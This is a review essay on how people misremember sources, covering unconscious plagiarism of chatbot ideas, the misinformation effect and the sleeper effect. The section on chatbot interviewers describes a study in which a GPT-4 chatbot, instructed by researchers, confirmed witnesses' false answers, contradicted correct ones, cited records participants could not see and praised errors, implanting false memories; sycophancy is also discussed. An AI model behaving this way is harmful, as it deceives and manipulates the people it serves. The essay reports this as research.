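People can also overrate their own knowledge without misattributing any particular fact. In nine experiments reported in 2015, Fisher, Goddu and Keil found that searching the internet for explanations made people think they had more knowledge in their own heads. The effect remained when the researchers controlled for the time people spent and the content they saw. After searching, participants also expected their brains to be more active while they answered unrelated questions. General overconfidence did not explain the results, and in the last three experiments the researchers traced the effect to querying a search engine.

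Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, confirmed in four experiments that people who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain things higher than people who read the same explanations without searching.

Both sets of experiments measured inflated confidence. Participants judged how much they knew or how well they could explain something, which doesn't show whether they had forgotten where they read a particular explanation. When the questions were unrelated to anything they had looked up, they had no remembered answer to attribute to the wrong source. A successful search may simply make people feel more competent.

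Adrian Ward, a marketing researcher at the University of Texas, tested source memory in one of his 2021 experiments. PsyPost's *People attribute information they found online to their own memory* describes the procedure. Participants who had used either Google or Wikipedia later saw 70 questions, 50 they had seen before and 20 new ones, and had to say whether they had answered each from their own knowledge or with the internet. The Google users were less accurate than the Wikipedia users and more often credited their own memory with information they had found online. In Texas McCombs' *We're Not as Smart as Google Makes Us Think We Are*, Ward explains that the boundary between internal and external knowledge blurs when people are constantly connected.

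Of these experiments, this one is the closest to what might happen with a chatbot, but guessing could explain part of the difference. If Google users were more inclined than other participants to answer "my own knowledge" when they had forgotten the source, they would have made more of these errors even with equally good memories. The result need not contradict the prediction that people seldom claim as their own what they merely read, because Ward's participants were also answering questions and so had some mental work of their own to remember.

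If the boundary blurs because access is easy, chatbots should blur it further, since they put the answer directly in front of the user. But a chatbot's answer comes as a reply from someone or something else, which may make it easier to remember as outside information than a line on a results page. Ward's comparison of Google with Wikipedia can't show which is right.

Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, had 246 people use ChatGPT to solve 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test and estimate their own scores. The participants scored about three points higher than a comparison population but overestimated their scores by about four points. They were judging how well they had done with ChatGPT's help, so they could misjudge their scores and still know exactly which answers came from the chatbot. To find out whether they also mistook its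 reasoning for their own, researchers would have to show them the problems again later and ask who had solved each one.

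## Remembering a chatbot's idea as one's own

If the business manager tells the budget meeting in good faith that removing the trays was her idea, she commits unconscious plagiarism, also called cryptomnesia. *Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas* (Gingerich and Sullivan, 2013) defines it as claiming another person's idea without remembering having encountered it before. Most experiments use a looser definition, since their participants know that other people offered ideas and only misremember who offered which. The manager, too, may remember the chat and forget only that the chatbot first suggested removing the trays.

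People can be held liable for copying even if they didn't realize they were doing it. A US court made the musician George Harrison pay damages because his song "My Sweet Lord" copied "He's So Fine", despite the claim that the copying was subconscious.

### Leaving the chatbot out on purpose

People also knowingly take credit for a chatbot's work. Draxler and colleagues named one form of this the "AI ghostwriter effect". As Zindulka and colleagues summarize it, people may feel little ownership of a text that an AI wrote for them and still not publicly name the AI as its author.

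A missing credit is therefore weak evidence that someone has forgotten the chatbot. If the manager's proposal doesn't mention a chatbot, she may have forgotten using one, or she may think that nobody credits a tool. Asking her privately would help if she has no reason to hide the answer. Leaving out the credit could also make forgetting more likely, because the document won't remind the writer that she used a chatbot. This is a guess, since the ghostwriter finding is about what people declare, not what they later remember.

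### Brown and Murphy's three tasks

Alan Brown and Dana Murphy published the first experiments on unconscious plagiarism in 1989, and most later researchers have used their method. Students in small groups first take turns naming examples of a category, such as kinds of birds. Each student then tries to recall only her own examples (the "recall-own" task). Finally, she tries to think of examples that nobody in the group has given (the "generate-new" task).

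A student can plagiarize in either task, but for different reasons. If she lists a classmate's "parrot" among her own examples, she remembers the word but attributes it to the wrong person, which is a failure of source memory. If she offers "parrot" as a new example, she has failed to notice that someone has already given it, which is a failure of item memory. The manager who says "I suggested removing the trays" makes the recall-own error. She would make the generate-new error if she tried to think of new ways to cut waste and came up with removing the trays, believing the idea was new.

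Preston and Wegner (2007), in *The Eureka Error*, put the rate of plagiarism with this method at about 3% to 9%. The Marginalian's *The Psychology of Cryptomnesia* (2014) quotes the psychologist Ronald Kellogg, who reports that 75% of Brown and Murphy's participants plagiarized at least once in the recall-own task and 70% in the generate-new task. The figures are compatible because each participant gave many answers. Someone who gives 16 answers, with an 8% risk of plagiarism on each, has a 74% chance of plagiarizing at least once (1 − 0.92¹⁶).

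Some of those slips may not have been honest mistakes. In *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*, Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016) point out that Brown and Murphy made participants recall as many examples as they had originally given. A student who remembered only three of her four birds may have filled the last line with a classmate's, knowing or suspecting that it wasn't hers. Later researchers often let participants leave lines blank, and people still plagiarized. In a study by Defeldre and co-authors (2003) that did not require a fixed number of answers, participants were less sure of plagiarized answers than of correct ones, but were still very sure of a large share of the plagiarized ones.

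People can also mistake a computer's ideas for their own. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), Marsh and Bower had people take turns with a "computer partner" at finding words in letter puzzles, and they observed substantially more plagiarism than Brown and Murphy had. But the task also differed from Brown and Murphy's bird lists, so the computer may not be the reason. One likely reason is that remembering a word from a puzzle gives people little clue to who found it.

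Landau and Marsh (1997), in *Monitoring Source in an Unconscious Plagiarism Paradigm*, tested that kind of explanation. Recall-own plagiarism rose when they made a participant's own solutions hard to tell from the partner's, and fell when they made the two easier to tell apart. Neither change affected the generate-new task. These results would be expected if people can avoid repeating an old idea by noticing that it seems familiar, but need more detailed memories to know whose it was. A chatbot that answers in the user's own terms, on a topic she has just raised, should make her ideas hard to tell from its own.

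How carefully people check where an idea came from also affects whether they mistake it for their own. *Understanding Unconscious Plagiarism* (Elliman, 2009) describes experiments by Marsh, Landau and Hicks in which people plagiarized more when they had to produce new ideas under time pressure, and less when the researchers told them to consider carefully where their ideas came from. People were also better at identifying whose an idea was when asked directly than when they were busy solving a problem, as someone drafting a proposal is.

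### Improving an idea makes it feel like one's own

Brown and Murphy's participants encountered each word once and did nothing more with it. In real disputes over ideas, people have usually thought about an idea for some time and developed it. Stark, Perfect and Newstead (2005), in *When elaboration leads to appropriation*, added this stage to the method. Groups first produced ideas in a creative task. Participants then thought of improvements to a quarter of the ideas, imagined and rated another quarter, heard another quarter again, and did not return to the rest. A week later, they tried to recall their own ideas.

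Improving ideas and imagining them helped participants equally to recall their own, but only improving ideas led participants to claim more of other people's. In a second experiment, the researchers offered money for avoiding plagiarism. According to Elliman, 75% of participants still claimed at least one idea that wasn't theirs, and nobody earned the reward.

The size of the effect depends on what researchers count. Elliman reports that in a 2007 experiment by Stark and Perfect, people claimed as their own 8.8% of the other people's ideas they had improved, 3.3% of those they had imagined and 3.1% of those they had heard again. Perfect and Stark (2012), in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, instead give the share of the ideas people listed as their own that came from someone else. They ran two experiments, with 27 and 29 students, who either invented unusual uses for objects such as a brick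 or proposed improvements to student life.

| What the student had done with the idea | Unusual uses | Student life |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 15.6% | 26.8% |
| Imagined it | 15.6% | 21.7% |
| Improved it for her own use | 36.6% | 41.5% |
| Improved it for an older person's use | 36.2% | 41.1% |

These percentages are high partly because people recall only some of their own ideas a week later. Still, more than a third of the improved ideas students listed as their own were somebody else's.

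The Plymouth researchers who ran these studies have ruled out several explanations. Familiarity alone doesn't explain the false claims, since imagining an idea makes it as memorable as improving it does. Added detail alone isn't enough either. In *Elaboration inflation* (2006), Stark and Perfect found that participants who imagined ideas another participant had already improved claimed no more of them than usual. In a further study, the researchers gave participants arbitrary ratings of the ideas and said they came from judges. False claims depended on how many improvements a participant had made, not on how good she thought the idea was. The researchers also ruled out personal relevance, because students were just as likely to claim an idea they had adapted for a pensioner as one they had adapted for themselves (last two rows of the table).

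Asking people directly where an idea came from doesn't remove the effect either. *The Effects of Idea Elaboration on Unconscious Plagiarism* (Stark, 2005) also used source tests, which asked participants who had come up with each idea. Participants still falsely claimed ideas they had improved as their own, and did so far more often when they had improved an idea more than once. Imagining an idea more than once made no difference. Perfect and Stark note that two rounds of improvement can produce up to 13 times as many plagiarized ideas as no further thought.

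Without such work, people are more inclined to credit their own ideas to someone else than to claim another person's. Hollins and colleagues asked people who had worked in pairs to recall either their own ideas or their partner's. Participants listed their own ideas as their partner's more often than they listed their partner's ideas as their own. In an earlier experiment, which Hollins and colleagues review, Perfect, Field and Jones found the same for ideas that participants had left alone and the reverse for ideas they had improved.

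If the manager only pictures the canteen without trays, or asks the chatbot to develop the idea and reads the result, she should be little more likely to remember the idea as her own. Working out how the plan would suit her school should raise that risk, and each further revision should raise it again.

### Effort as a sign of authorship

According to the source monitoring framework, people identify an idea as their own partly from memories of the mental work they put into it. Someone who improves another person's idea does much the same work as its inventor, so she forms similar memories. She also has a memory of hearing or reading the idea. If that memory has faded by the time she is asked where the idea came from, or if she gives it less weight, her memories of working on the idea make it seem like her own.

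Imagining an idea leaves mostly mental images, which people don't confuse with the work of inventing it. This explains why an idea can become much more vivid without people becoming any more likely to remember it as their own. It also suggests that careful users are more likely than careless ones to mistake a chatbot's idea for their own, because someone who pastes an answer unchanged does little that she could later confuse with inventing it.

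Preston and Wegner showed that even irrelevant effort can mislead people. Twenty-six students believed they were taking turns solving anagrams with a partner on a computer. Each anagram stayed on the screen for four seconds before the solution appeared. The students had to squeeze a handgrip whenever a red dot appeared. The researchers counted an answer as plagiarized only if a student later remembered her partner's anagram as her own and was fairly sure she had solved it in time.

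The students plagiarized 10.5% of the solutions when they squeezed the grip during the problem and let go as the solution appeared. They plagiarized 6.2% when they did not squeeze, 5.0% when they squeezed only during the solution and 2.8% when they squeezed throughout. Preston and Wegner conclude that people recognize their own thinking partly by effort that ends when the answer comes. They reject the idea that squeezing merely distracted students from noticing the source, because distraction should have caused the most plagiarism when students squeezed while the solution was on the screen. In later experiments, a hard-to-read font had the same effect as the grip, but plagiarism declined when participants paid attention to where the effort came from.

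Chatbot users often struggle with a problem, describe it in a message, and then read a clear solution. If the result carries over to this situation, the relief could make the solution feel partly earned even before they have done anything with it. No experiment has tested this with a chatbot.

### Ideas and sentences made with a chatbot

The experiment by Zindulka and colleagues comes closest to ordinary work with a chatbot. Three quarters of its 184 participants used AI tools at least several times a week. Each participant gave five ideas for each of eight problems, in one to three keywords per idea, and then wrote a sentence about each of the 40 ideas. They had a chatbot for only some of the problems and, when writing the sentences, for only some of the ideas. About a week later, they took an unexpected memory test.

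The researchers thus obtained all four combinations of who had the idea, the participant or the chatbot, and who wrote the sentence. One participant pasted in the chatbot's idea "Resilient Infrastructure" and then explained in their own words what such buildings and roads would do. Another thought of having each student in a group write one paragraph of an essay, and had the chatbot put this idea into a sentence.

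During the test, participants saw the sentences but not the keywords. If they recognized a sentence, they answered "on my own" or "with AI support" once for its idea and once for its wording, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The table gives the researchers' statistical estimates.

| Idea | Sentence | Right about the idea | Confidence about the idea | Right about the sentence |
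|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Alone | 92.4% | 85.2 | 91.5% |
| With chatbot | Alone | 37.7% | 80.0 | 79.0% |
| Alone | With chatbot | 64.0% | 80.3 | 80.0% |
| With chatbot | With chatbot | 79.3% | 78.9 | 89.2% |

Participants who had written a sentence about a chatbot's idea did worse than chance at remembering whose idea it was, saying it was their own about 62% of the time. When the chatbot had worded a participant's own idea, the participant credited the chatbot with the idea in 36% of cases.

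Zindulka and colleagues also express the drop from 92.4% to 37.7% as a 95% fall in the odds of a correct answer. Odds are the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, which fell from about 12:1 to about 3:5. The share of correct answers fell by much less than 95%.

Participants were only about five points less confident about chatbot ideas they had put into words themselves than about work they had done entirely alone. When they had done everything themselves, they were about eleven points more confident in right answers about who had the idea than in wrong ones. When the chatbot had supplied only the idea or only the wording, this gap was less than two points and could have been due to chance. After such mixed work, a person's certainty that she had the idea is therefore little evidence that she did. Confidence about who had written the sentence was a better guide whenever the chatbot had been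 involved, with a gap of about six to eleven points between right and wrong answers.

At the end, participants estimated how many of their answers had been right. They overestimated their scores by 12% for ideas (about 56 guessed for every 50 correct) and by 6% for sentences. The overestimate is modest, but people who thought they had done well on ideas did not reliably score higher than those who thought they had done badly.

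### The fitted processing tree

Zindulka and colleagues also fitted two processing trees to the answers, one for ideas and one for sentences. The tree for ideas has the same structure as the simple tree for two sources. Participants recognized a sentence with probability *d* = 0.86, remembered the source of its idea with probability *s* = 0.39 and, if they didn't remember it, guessed "AI" with probability *g* = 0.43.

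Take 100 ideas that came from the chatbot. Participants recognize the sentences about 86 of them and fail to recognize the other 14. They remember that the chatbot supplied the idea in 86 × 0.39 = 33.5 cases, which leaves 52.5 in which they have to guess. They guess "AI" in 43% of these, or 22.6, and "on my own" in the remaining 29.9. Altogether,

P(credits AI | idea from AI) = *d*[*s* + (1 − *s*)*g*] = 0.86 × (0.39 + 0.61 × 0.43) ≈ 0.56

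P(credits oneself | idea from AI) = *d*(1 − *s*)(1 − *g*) = 0.86 × 0.61 × 0.57 ≈ 0.30

So people would correctly credit about 56% of the chatbot's ideas to AI, claim 30% as their own and fail to recognize 14%. Of every 56 correct answers, 23 would be lucky guesses.

This average hides the mixed case because the tree uses one value of *s* and one of *g* for all 40 ideas. Among recognized sentences, it implies that people are right about a chatbot's idea 65% of the time, whoever wrote the sentence. The table's estimates are 79.3% when the chatbot wrote it and 37.7% when the participant did. The tree can't produce a figure as low as 37.7%, because even people who remembered nothing would be right 43% of the time by guessing "AI" at that rate. Participants must have been much more inclined to answer "on my own" when they had written the sentence themselves.

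A rough calculation shows how much more. The difference between the two rates of "AI" answers estimates memory, and what remains gives the guessing rate, as in the example of the chatbot and the encyclopedia.

| Who wrote the sentence | Said "AI" to the chatbot's ideas | Said "AI" to their own ideas | Memory for the idea's source | Guessing "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | 37.7% | 7.6% | 0.30 | 0.11 |
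| Chatbot | 79.3% | 36.0% | 0.43 | 0.63 |

The memory and guessing figures in this table are not from Zindulka and colleagues. They were calculated by assuming that people remember the source equally well for their own ideas and the chatbot's, and from percentages that are themselves estimates. But the pattern is too large to be due to rounding. Memory for the idea's source differs somewhat between the rows, while guessing changes almost sixfold. When participants didn't remember who had the idea, they apparently assumed it was whoever had written the sentence.

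Zindulka and colleagues conclude that people remember better when the chatbot is involved in both the idea and the sentence, or in neither. The calculation suggests that much of this benefit comes from people assuming that an idea and its sentence share a source. People who assume this will be right whenever the two do share a source, even if their memory is poor. Participants were also more likely to forget a sentence altogether when both it and the idea came from the chatbot. They recognized an estimated 88% of these sentences, compared with 95% or more in every other combination.

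### Why people guessed "self" for ideas and "AI" for sentences

Averaged over all combinations, people who didn't remember the source tended slightly to credit themselves with ideas (0.43 for "AI") and the chatbot with sentences (0.60). The "it had to be you" effect would have led them to credit the chatbot with both.

Participants remembered the source of sentences much more often than the source of ideas (0.62 against 0.39). Zindulka and colleagues attribute this to differences between the two kinds of memory. An idea has no typeface or wording, so it resembles a thought, and people who then wrote about it had also done some thinking of their own. A fluent sentence looks like something a chatbot would produce. Participants could also see the sentence during the test, and 58% said they had used its style, such as tone, length, or British or American spelling, to judge its source. Such clues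 may account for part of the advantage for sentences.

The researchers doubt that style explains most of their participants' accuracy, because people who try to identify AI-written text are usually right only 50% to 55% of the time, while their participants judged 80% to 90% of the sentences correctly. But this comparison may understate the role of style, because people in the other studies judged strangers' writing. Someone judging her own writing can rely on knowing her habits, for example that she never writes "robust".

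The high rate of false claims to the chatbot's ideas fits Stark and Perfect's findings, since writing a sentence about an idea is a way of developing it. A processing tree has no separate branch for people who sincerely misremember, so it would count such claims as guesses. But developing an idea doesn't easily explain why people attributed 36% of their own ideas to the chatbot when it had written the sentence. Both errors make sense if people saw the sentence and assumed that whoever wrote it also had the idea. Both processes may have contributed, and showing participants the keywords without the sentence would be one way to tell them apart.

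### What counted as the chatbot's idea

The experiment recorded whether the chatbot was available for a task, not who first thought of an idea. A participant who was asked about plastic in the oceans may have thought of recycling before she opened the chat and pasted "recycling programs" from the answer. If she later said that the idea was hers, the researchers would have counted her as wrong. The phrase "with AI support" is also ambiguous. It covers both ideas that the chatbot supplied and ideas that it helped the participant find, so two people with identical memories could reasonably answer differently.

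Participants also couldn't use the chatbot as most people do. When it was available for ideas, they had to paste from its answers and could delete words but not type any. If the Plymouth results are a guide, adapting ideas more freely would probably have produced more false claims. Copying and pasting is also distinctive, which may have helped some people remember the chatbot. But a few pasted keywords are easier to forget than an answer to a question someone cares about.

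Participants in the study by Zindulka and colleagues wrote or pasted a sentence for every idea, so the study can't show what the writing added. No ideas came from another person, so it also can't show whether people claim a chatbot's ideas more readily than a colleague's. The researchers tested only one small model, GPT-4.1 mini, and one delay, and they withheld the chat history that many users could consult.

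No direct replication seems to have appeared since the study was published in April 2026. The older findings have more support. Hollins and colleagues list a dozen studies, from several research groups, that repeated Brown and Murphy's basic result. The evidence that improving an idea leads people to claim it comes largely from one laboratory in Plymouth. Elliman, a student there, found this effect again with 37 participants, but found that reading a partner's idea aloud did not reliably lead people to claim it, although they had heard it in their own voice.

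## Remembering a suggested detail as something seen

The business manager may remember seeing half-full plates in the canteen when she only read about them in the chatbot's answer. This is the misinformation effect, in which misleading information that people encounter after an event distorts their memory of it. It is a different error from claiming the chatbot's idea as her own.

The word "misinformation" has a different meaning in memory research than in the news. The misleading detail can be trivial, and nobody has to intend to deceive. The manager's chatbot may have been describing canteens in general, and half-full plates may be common in most of them. *False memories to fake news* (2026) describes how the term spread from memory research to a field that since 2016 has dealt mostly with elections, social media and what people come to believe about the world.

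The psychologist Elizabeth Loftus began this research in the 1970s. She and John Palmer showed people a film of a car accident and found that their estimates of the cars' speed depended on whether the question used the word "hit", "bumped" or "contacted". In a later experiment by Loftus and her colleagues, people saw slides of a car at a stop sign and then answered a question that mentioned a yield sign. Many of them later picked the slide with the yield sign as the one they had seen. In The Atlantic's *Chatbots Are Primed to Warp Reality*, Loftus said that slipping a falsehood into a seemingly unrelated question is one of the most powerful ways to manipulate memory.

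### Three explanations

Loftus's first explanation was that the new detail overwrites the old one. The memory of a yield sign replaces the memory of a stop sign, which is lost.

Another explanation is source misattribution. The person remembers the yield sign from the question but thinks she saw it in the slides. Her memory of the stop sign may still exist, or she may never have noticed it.

People may also give a wrong answer without any change in their memory, because they go along with the questioner. Someone who isn't sure what she saw, and who assumes the experimenter knows, may answer "yield sign" while remembering that she got it from the question.

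Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza pointed out in 1985 that the usual test can't distinguish between these explanations. Suppose 100 people watch a film in which a workman picks up a hammer, and only 40 notice which tool it is. If everyone then has to choose between a hammer and a screwdriver, those 40 answer correctly and half of the other 60 guess correctly, which makes 70 right answers. Now suppose that all 100 read a text that mentions a screwdriver before the test, and that 30 of the 60 who missed the hammer remember this and answer "screwdriver". Half of the remaining 30 guess correctly, so the total falls to 55, although nobody has lost a memory of the hammer. When McCloskey and Zaragoza replaced the screwdriver in the test with a wrench, people who had read the misleading text did about as well as people who hadn't.

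Overwriting also can't explain why the effect occurs when the misleading description comes first. Stephen Lindsay and Marcia Johnson, two of the psychologists behind the source monitoring framework, had people read a misleading description of a photograph before seeing it. These people, too, claimed to have seen objects that only the description mentioned, although they had no memory of the photograph to overwrite when they read the description. With this order, the errors can disappear if the test shows the objects instead of naming them, presumably because a picture is easier to compare with what one saw.

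Misleading information can do some damage to the original memory. Researchers have found that when people recall an event in their own words, they remember its details less well where a text misled them, even after allowing for guessing. The same people sometimes also confuse what they read with what they saw. A person may therefore rely on what she read because she has trouble retrieving what she saw.

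### Asking where each detail came from

Lindsay and Johnson tested the second explanation more directly in *The Eyewitness Suggestibility Effect and Memory for Source* (1989). Participants saw a picture and then read a text about it. For some of them, the text mentioned objects that were not in the picture. In the final test, one group only had to say whether each object had been in the picture. The other group had to say whether it had been in the picture, the text, both or neither. The first group often said that objects mentioned only in the text had been in the picture. The misinformation effect disappeared in the second group.

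So these participants still knew where the objects came from, but the yes-or-no question had not led them to use that knowledge. They could quickly answer "yes" because an object seemed familiar. This fits the source monitoring framework's distinction between quick and more deliberate judgments. It also fits the idea that people go along with the experimenter. Participants had good reason to think that the text described the picture correctly, so someone who remembered reading about an object might conclude that it had been in the picture. The longer list of answers let that person say truthfully that they had only read about it.

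*Source Memory and Eyewitness Suggestibility in Older Adults* reports the same pattern in 128 older people, a group that often has trouble remembering sources. They looked at a picture, described it in writing, and read either an accurate or a misleading text about it. They then described another scene before taking a surprise test. Reading the misleading text made participants more likely to say an object had been in the picture when they answered yes-or-no questions, but not when they had to name the source.

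Asking people where a detail came from doesn't always stop them from mistaking a suggestion for something they saw. In five experiments for *Source Misattributions and the Suggestibility of Eyewitness Memory* (1994), Zaragoza and Sean Lane tested whether people really believe they remember seeing things that were only suggested to them. Some participants did, but how often varied between experiments, and Zaragoza and Lane concluded that suggestion doesn't inevitably lead to such errors.

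The length of the delay probably also matters. Lindsay and Johnson's participants read the text right after they saw the picture and took the test in the same session, so their memories were fresh. Three weeks after her visit, the manager may remember much less of it when somebody asks her whether she saw the plates or read about them.

### A chatbot that interviews witnesses

Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, including Loftus, extended this research to chatbots in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024). They showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery in a store. After the participants played a short game of Pac-Man, the researchers randomly assigned 50 of them to each of four conditions. One group had no interview, and another filled in an online survey with 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading.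 A third group answered the same questions from a scripted chatbot, which went straight to the next question after each answer. The last group answered them from a generative chatbot, which used GPT-4 to comment on their answers. Both chatbot groups believed they were dealing with an AI police interviewer.

The misleading questions used the technique Loftus described to The Atlantic. One asked whether there was a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car". The robbers had come on foot, but a participant trying to remember a camera had no particular reason to think about the car.

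After another short break, all four groups answered questions such as "Did you see the robbers arrive by car?" on a scale from 1 (definitely no) to 7 (definitely yes). The researchers counted any answer above 4 on the five critical questions as a false memory. A week later, 194 of the participants answered the questions again. The table shows the average share of the five false details that participants accepted.

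| Interview | Same session | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

These are shares of details, not of people, although the paper in places describes the 36.4% as a share of users. People in the generative chatbot group accepted an average of 1.82 of the five details. Given the reported standard deviation of 1.24, at least two thirds of the group must have accepted one or more. In the group without an interview, the average was 0.54, so at most 54% can have done so.

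In the first session, the generative chatbot's replies led to reliably more false memories than either the survey or the scripted chatbot did. The scripted chatbot did not differ reliably from the survey, so there is no good evidence that misleading questions are more harmful in a chat window.

A week later, the group that had talked to the generative chatbot differed reliably only from the group without an interview. It accepted 1.8 times as many false details as that group, down from 3.4 times in the first session. Chan and colleagues suggest that false memories from chatbots may be more stable, because their number hardly changed while it rose in the survey group and the group without an interview. But the gap narrowed because the other groups made more errors, and one reason may be the test itself. In the first session, everyone answered questions about whether they had seen a car or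 a tattoo, so even people who had not heard of either from an interviewer now had a suggestion to remember.

The paper also reports that the generative chatbot roughly doubled people's confidence in their false memories, from 0.475 to 1.02 on a scale from 0 to 3. Every false memory scored at least 1 for confidence, so an average of 0.475 must include many zeros from people or questions without a false memory. Part of the increase may therefore reflect a higher number of false memories rather than greater confidence in them.

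### A chatbot with instructions to confirm errors

The generative chatbot misled people because its prompt instructed it to respond to false answers to misleading questions as if they were correct, using phrases such as "in line with the evidence". If a participant said that there had been a camera where the robbers left their car, the chatbot confirmed this, added that the camera had probably filmed the car, and praised the participant's attention to detail.

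The chatbot also contradicted people who were right. One participant wasn't sure that any of the robbers had a tattoo, and none of them did. The chatbot replied, "Your response does not coincide with the records we have", and said that the tattoo might have been hard to notice. In the later test, the participant reported seeing a tattoo.

The replies repeated the false detail, praised people for accepting it, added new false details and cited records that the participant could not see. Each of these could have affected memory, and the experiment can't show which mattered most. Chan and colleagues point to earlier evidence that repeating a suggestion makes people more likely to remember it as something they witnessed, especially when it comes up in different contexts, because its origin is then harder to identify.

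The experiment also cannot show that a chatbot is worse than a person, because no human interviewer took part. A human or a fixed script that confirmed every false answer might have led to as many false memories. Chan and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a social robot gave people wrong information before a recognition test. The robot's influence was comparable to a human's, and people wrongly accepted 77% of the false words it had supplied.

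GPT-4 is an old model, but the prompt was easy to follow, so a newer model with the same instructions could presumably do it too. How often chatbots behave like this without such instructions is a separate question. They do have some tendency to agree with their users (sycophancy), which Chan and colleagues consider a likely way for false memories to become entrenched. But a sycophantic chatbot would have agreed with the participant who doubted the tattoo, and this one did not.

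### Were these errors about the source?

Chan and colleagues did not ask participants where they remembered the car from, so the results do not show that participants mistook a memory of the interview for a memory of the video. The test question was "Did you see…?", and participants could not answer that the interviewer had mentioned the car. Lindsay and Johnson's participants made errors on this kind of test, but the errors disappeared when they were asked about the source.

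A participant who answered "yes" to the question about the tattoo may have sincerely remembered seeing one, or she may have had no such memory and trusted the police chatbot, which claimed to have records. The wording "Did you see" should discourage a "yes" based only on trust, but an unsure participant could reason that if there was a tattoo, she must have seen it.

The second session provides a little evidence against mere compliance. People took it online a week later, with no chatbot to agree with, and the generative chatbot group accepted as many false details as before. But they could still have believed what the chatbot had told them, or repeated answers they remembered giving. The researchers also looked for characteristics that predicted false memories in the first session. People who thought AI more trustworthy did not reliably have more false memories. One might expect them to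 if trust were the main cause, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule that out.

The same analysis found more false memories among people who had less experience with chatbots, had more experience with AI in general, or were interested in crime. Because the two kinds of experience had opposite associations with false memories, and the analysis covered 16 characteristics at once, these findings need to be replicated before anyone uses them to predict who is at risk.

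### Confirming feedback from human interviewers

Research on human interviewers provides better evidence that confirmation can alter memory. In these experiments, an interviewer makes people answer questions about things that never happened, so they have to invent answers. Across many studies, some participants later remember their inventions as real, and the effect seems stronger if the interviewer confirmed the answer. Zaragoza and colleagues reported in 2001 that such feedback led to more false memories and made people more confident in them.

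In two experiments, Rich and colleagues made witnesses invent events during an interview and responded either neutrally or with confirmation such as "that's right!" A week later, the witnesses described in their own words what they had seen, without being asked about particular details. Those who had received confirmation included more of the invented events.

In the second experiment, the researchers warned the witnesses about the misleading interview before they gave their accounts. Confirmation still led to more inventions in these accounts, though there were somewhat fewer overall than in the first experiment. After such a warning, trust in the interviewer can't easily explain the result. Lack of knowledge can't explain it either, since the witnesses knew during the interview that they were making things up. Most plausibly, some of them had come to mistake their own inventions for memories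 of the event.

Some of the false memories in the robbery experiment were therefore probably source errors too, because the generative chatbot gave the same kind of feedback, but this doesn't show how many. The chatbot supplied the car and the tattoo, whereas Rich and colleagues' witnesses had to think up their own details, and that effort could make a detail easier to remember. Researchers could test this better by repeating the robbery experiment, warning participants that the interviewer had made mistakes, and asking whether each detail came from the video, the interview, both or neither. Apart from guesses, any false details that participants still attributed to the video would be source errors.

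### A chatbot that slips errors into a conversation

Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Slip Through the Chat*, studied people discussing an article with a chatbot, which is closer to everyday use than an AI police interview. Each of the 180 participants read an article and then did nothing further, read an honest or misleading summary of it, or discussed it with an honest or misleading chatbot. The misleading chatbot mixed false points with true ones.

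Hedrih (2026) reports in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* that the articles were about elections in Thailand, drug development and shoplifting in the UK. Each condition had 36 participants, and the chatbot ran on GPT-4o. Afterwards, participants answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to 15 questions about whether particular points had appeared in the original article. Ten of the points had appeared, and five were misinformation.

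People who had talked to the misleading chatbot falsely remembered the most points and correctly remembered the fewest. According to the paper's abstract, the misleading summary also increased false memories, though less than the misleading chatbot did. But Hedrih writes that the summary group had only slightly more false memories than the control and honest groups, and that the difference could have been due to chance. With 36 people in a group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Either way, the conversation had a larger effect than the summary, but it isn't clear why. People may have spent longer on the conversation, seen the false points more than once, or put them into words themselves.

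Participants in this experiment had to say whether a point had appeared in the article, which is closer to a question about the source. Someone who remembered that only the chatbot had mentioned the point could correctly answer "no". But participants could not name the chatbot as the source, and the test did not make them consider it for each point. Lindsay and Johnson's yes-or-no group similarly had to say whether an object had been in the picture. Participants may also have assumed that a chatbot discussing the article would stick to what was in it, so someone who remembered that the chatbot had mentioned a point, but not whether the article had, could reasonably have answered "yes".

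These participants had less to help them tell their sources apart than the robbery witnesses did, because both sources were on-screen texts about the same subject, rather than a video and a typed conversation. The source monitoring framework would therefore predict more confusion after the article than after the video, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to test this prediction by comparing their results.

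The experiments also differ in their effect on people's confidence. People who had talked to the misleading chatbot about an article were less confident in what they remembered than any of the groups that had read a summary or used the honest chatbot. In the robbery experiment, the interviews did not reliably change people's confidence in their correct memories. One possible reason for the difference is that the article group noticed that the chatbot's version didn't match what they had read and began to doubt both. Hedrih also notes that participants answered right after the experiment about subjects with no personal importance to them, so the results can't show whether the doubt or the false memories would last.

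Pictures can mislead memory too. In another experiment by the same group, summarized by the MIT Media Lab, people looked at photographs and later saw either the same photographs again or AI-altered versions. Those who saw AI-generated videos made from altered photographs had 2.05 times as many false recollections as those who saw the unaltered photographs, and were 1.19 times as confident in them. The framework predicts this result, because people take visual detail as a sign that they saw something. If the manager's chatbot had shown her a picture of a canteen table instead of mentioning half-full plates, she would probably find it harder to tell the picture from her memory of the visit.

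## Doubted claims that gain belief with time

People can also come to believe a claim more over time, even though they once had reason to doubt it. This is called the sleeper effect. The business manager would show it if she came to believe the claim about trays more without having learned anything new. Psychologists call the information that first made her doubt the claim a discounting cue, which here is the fact that a chatbot wrote it.

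### From army films to failed replications

The name dates from the Second World War, when the US Army showed soldiers the propaganda film series *Why We Fight*. Carl Hovland and two colleagues asked soldiers for their opinions either five days or nine weeks after a film, and compared them with soldiers who had not seen it. The film made a bigger difference after nine weeks. In their 1949 report, they suggested several explanations. One was that people forget the source of information sooner than the information itself, so distrust of the source gradually stops weakening the effect of a well-made message.

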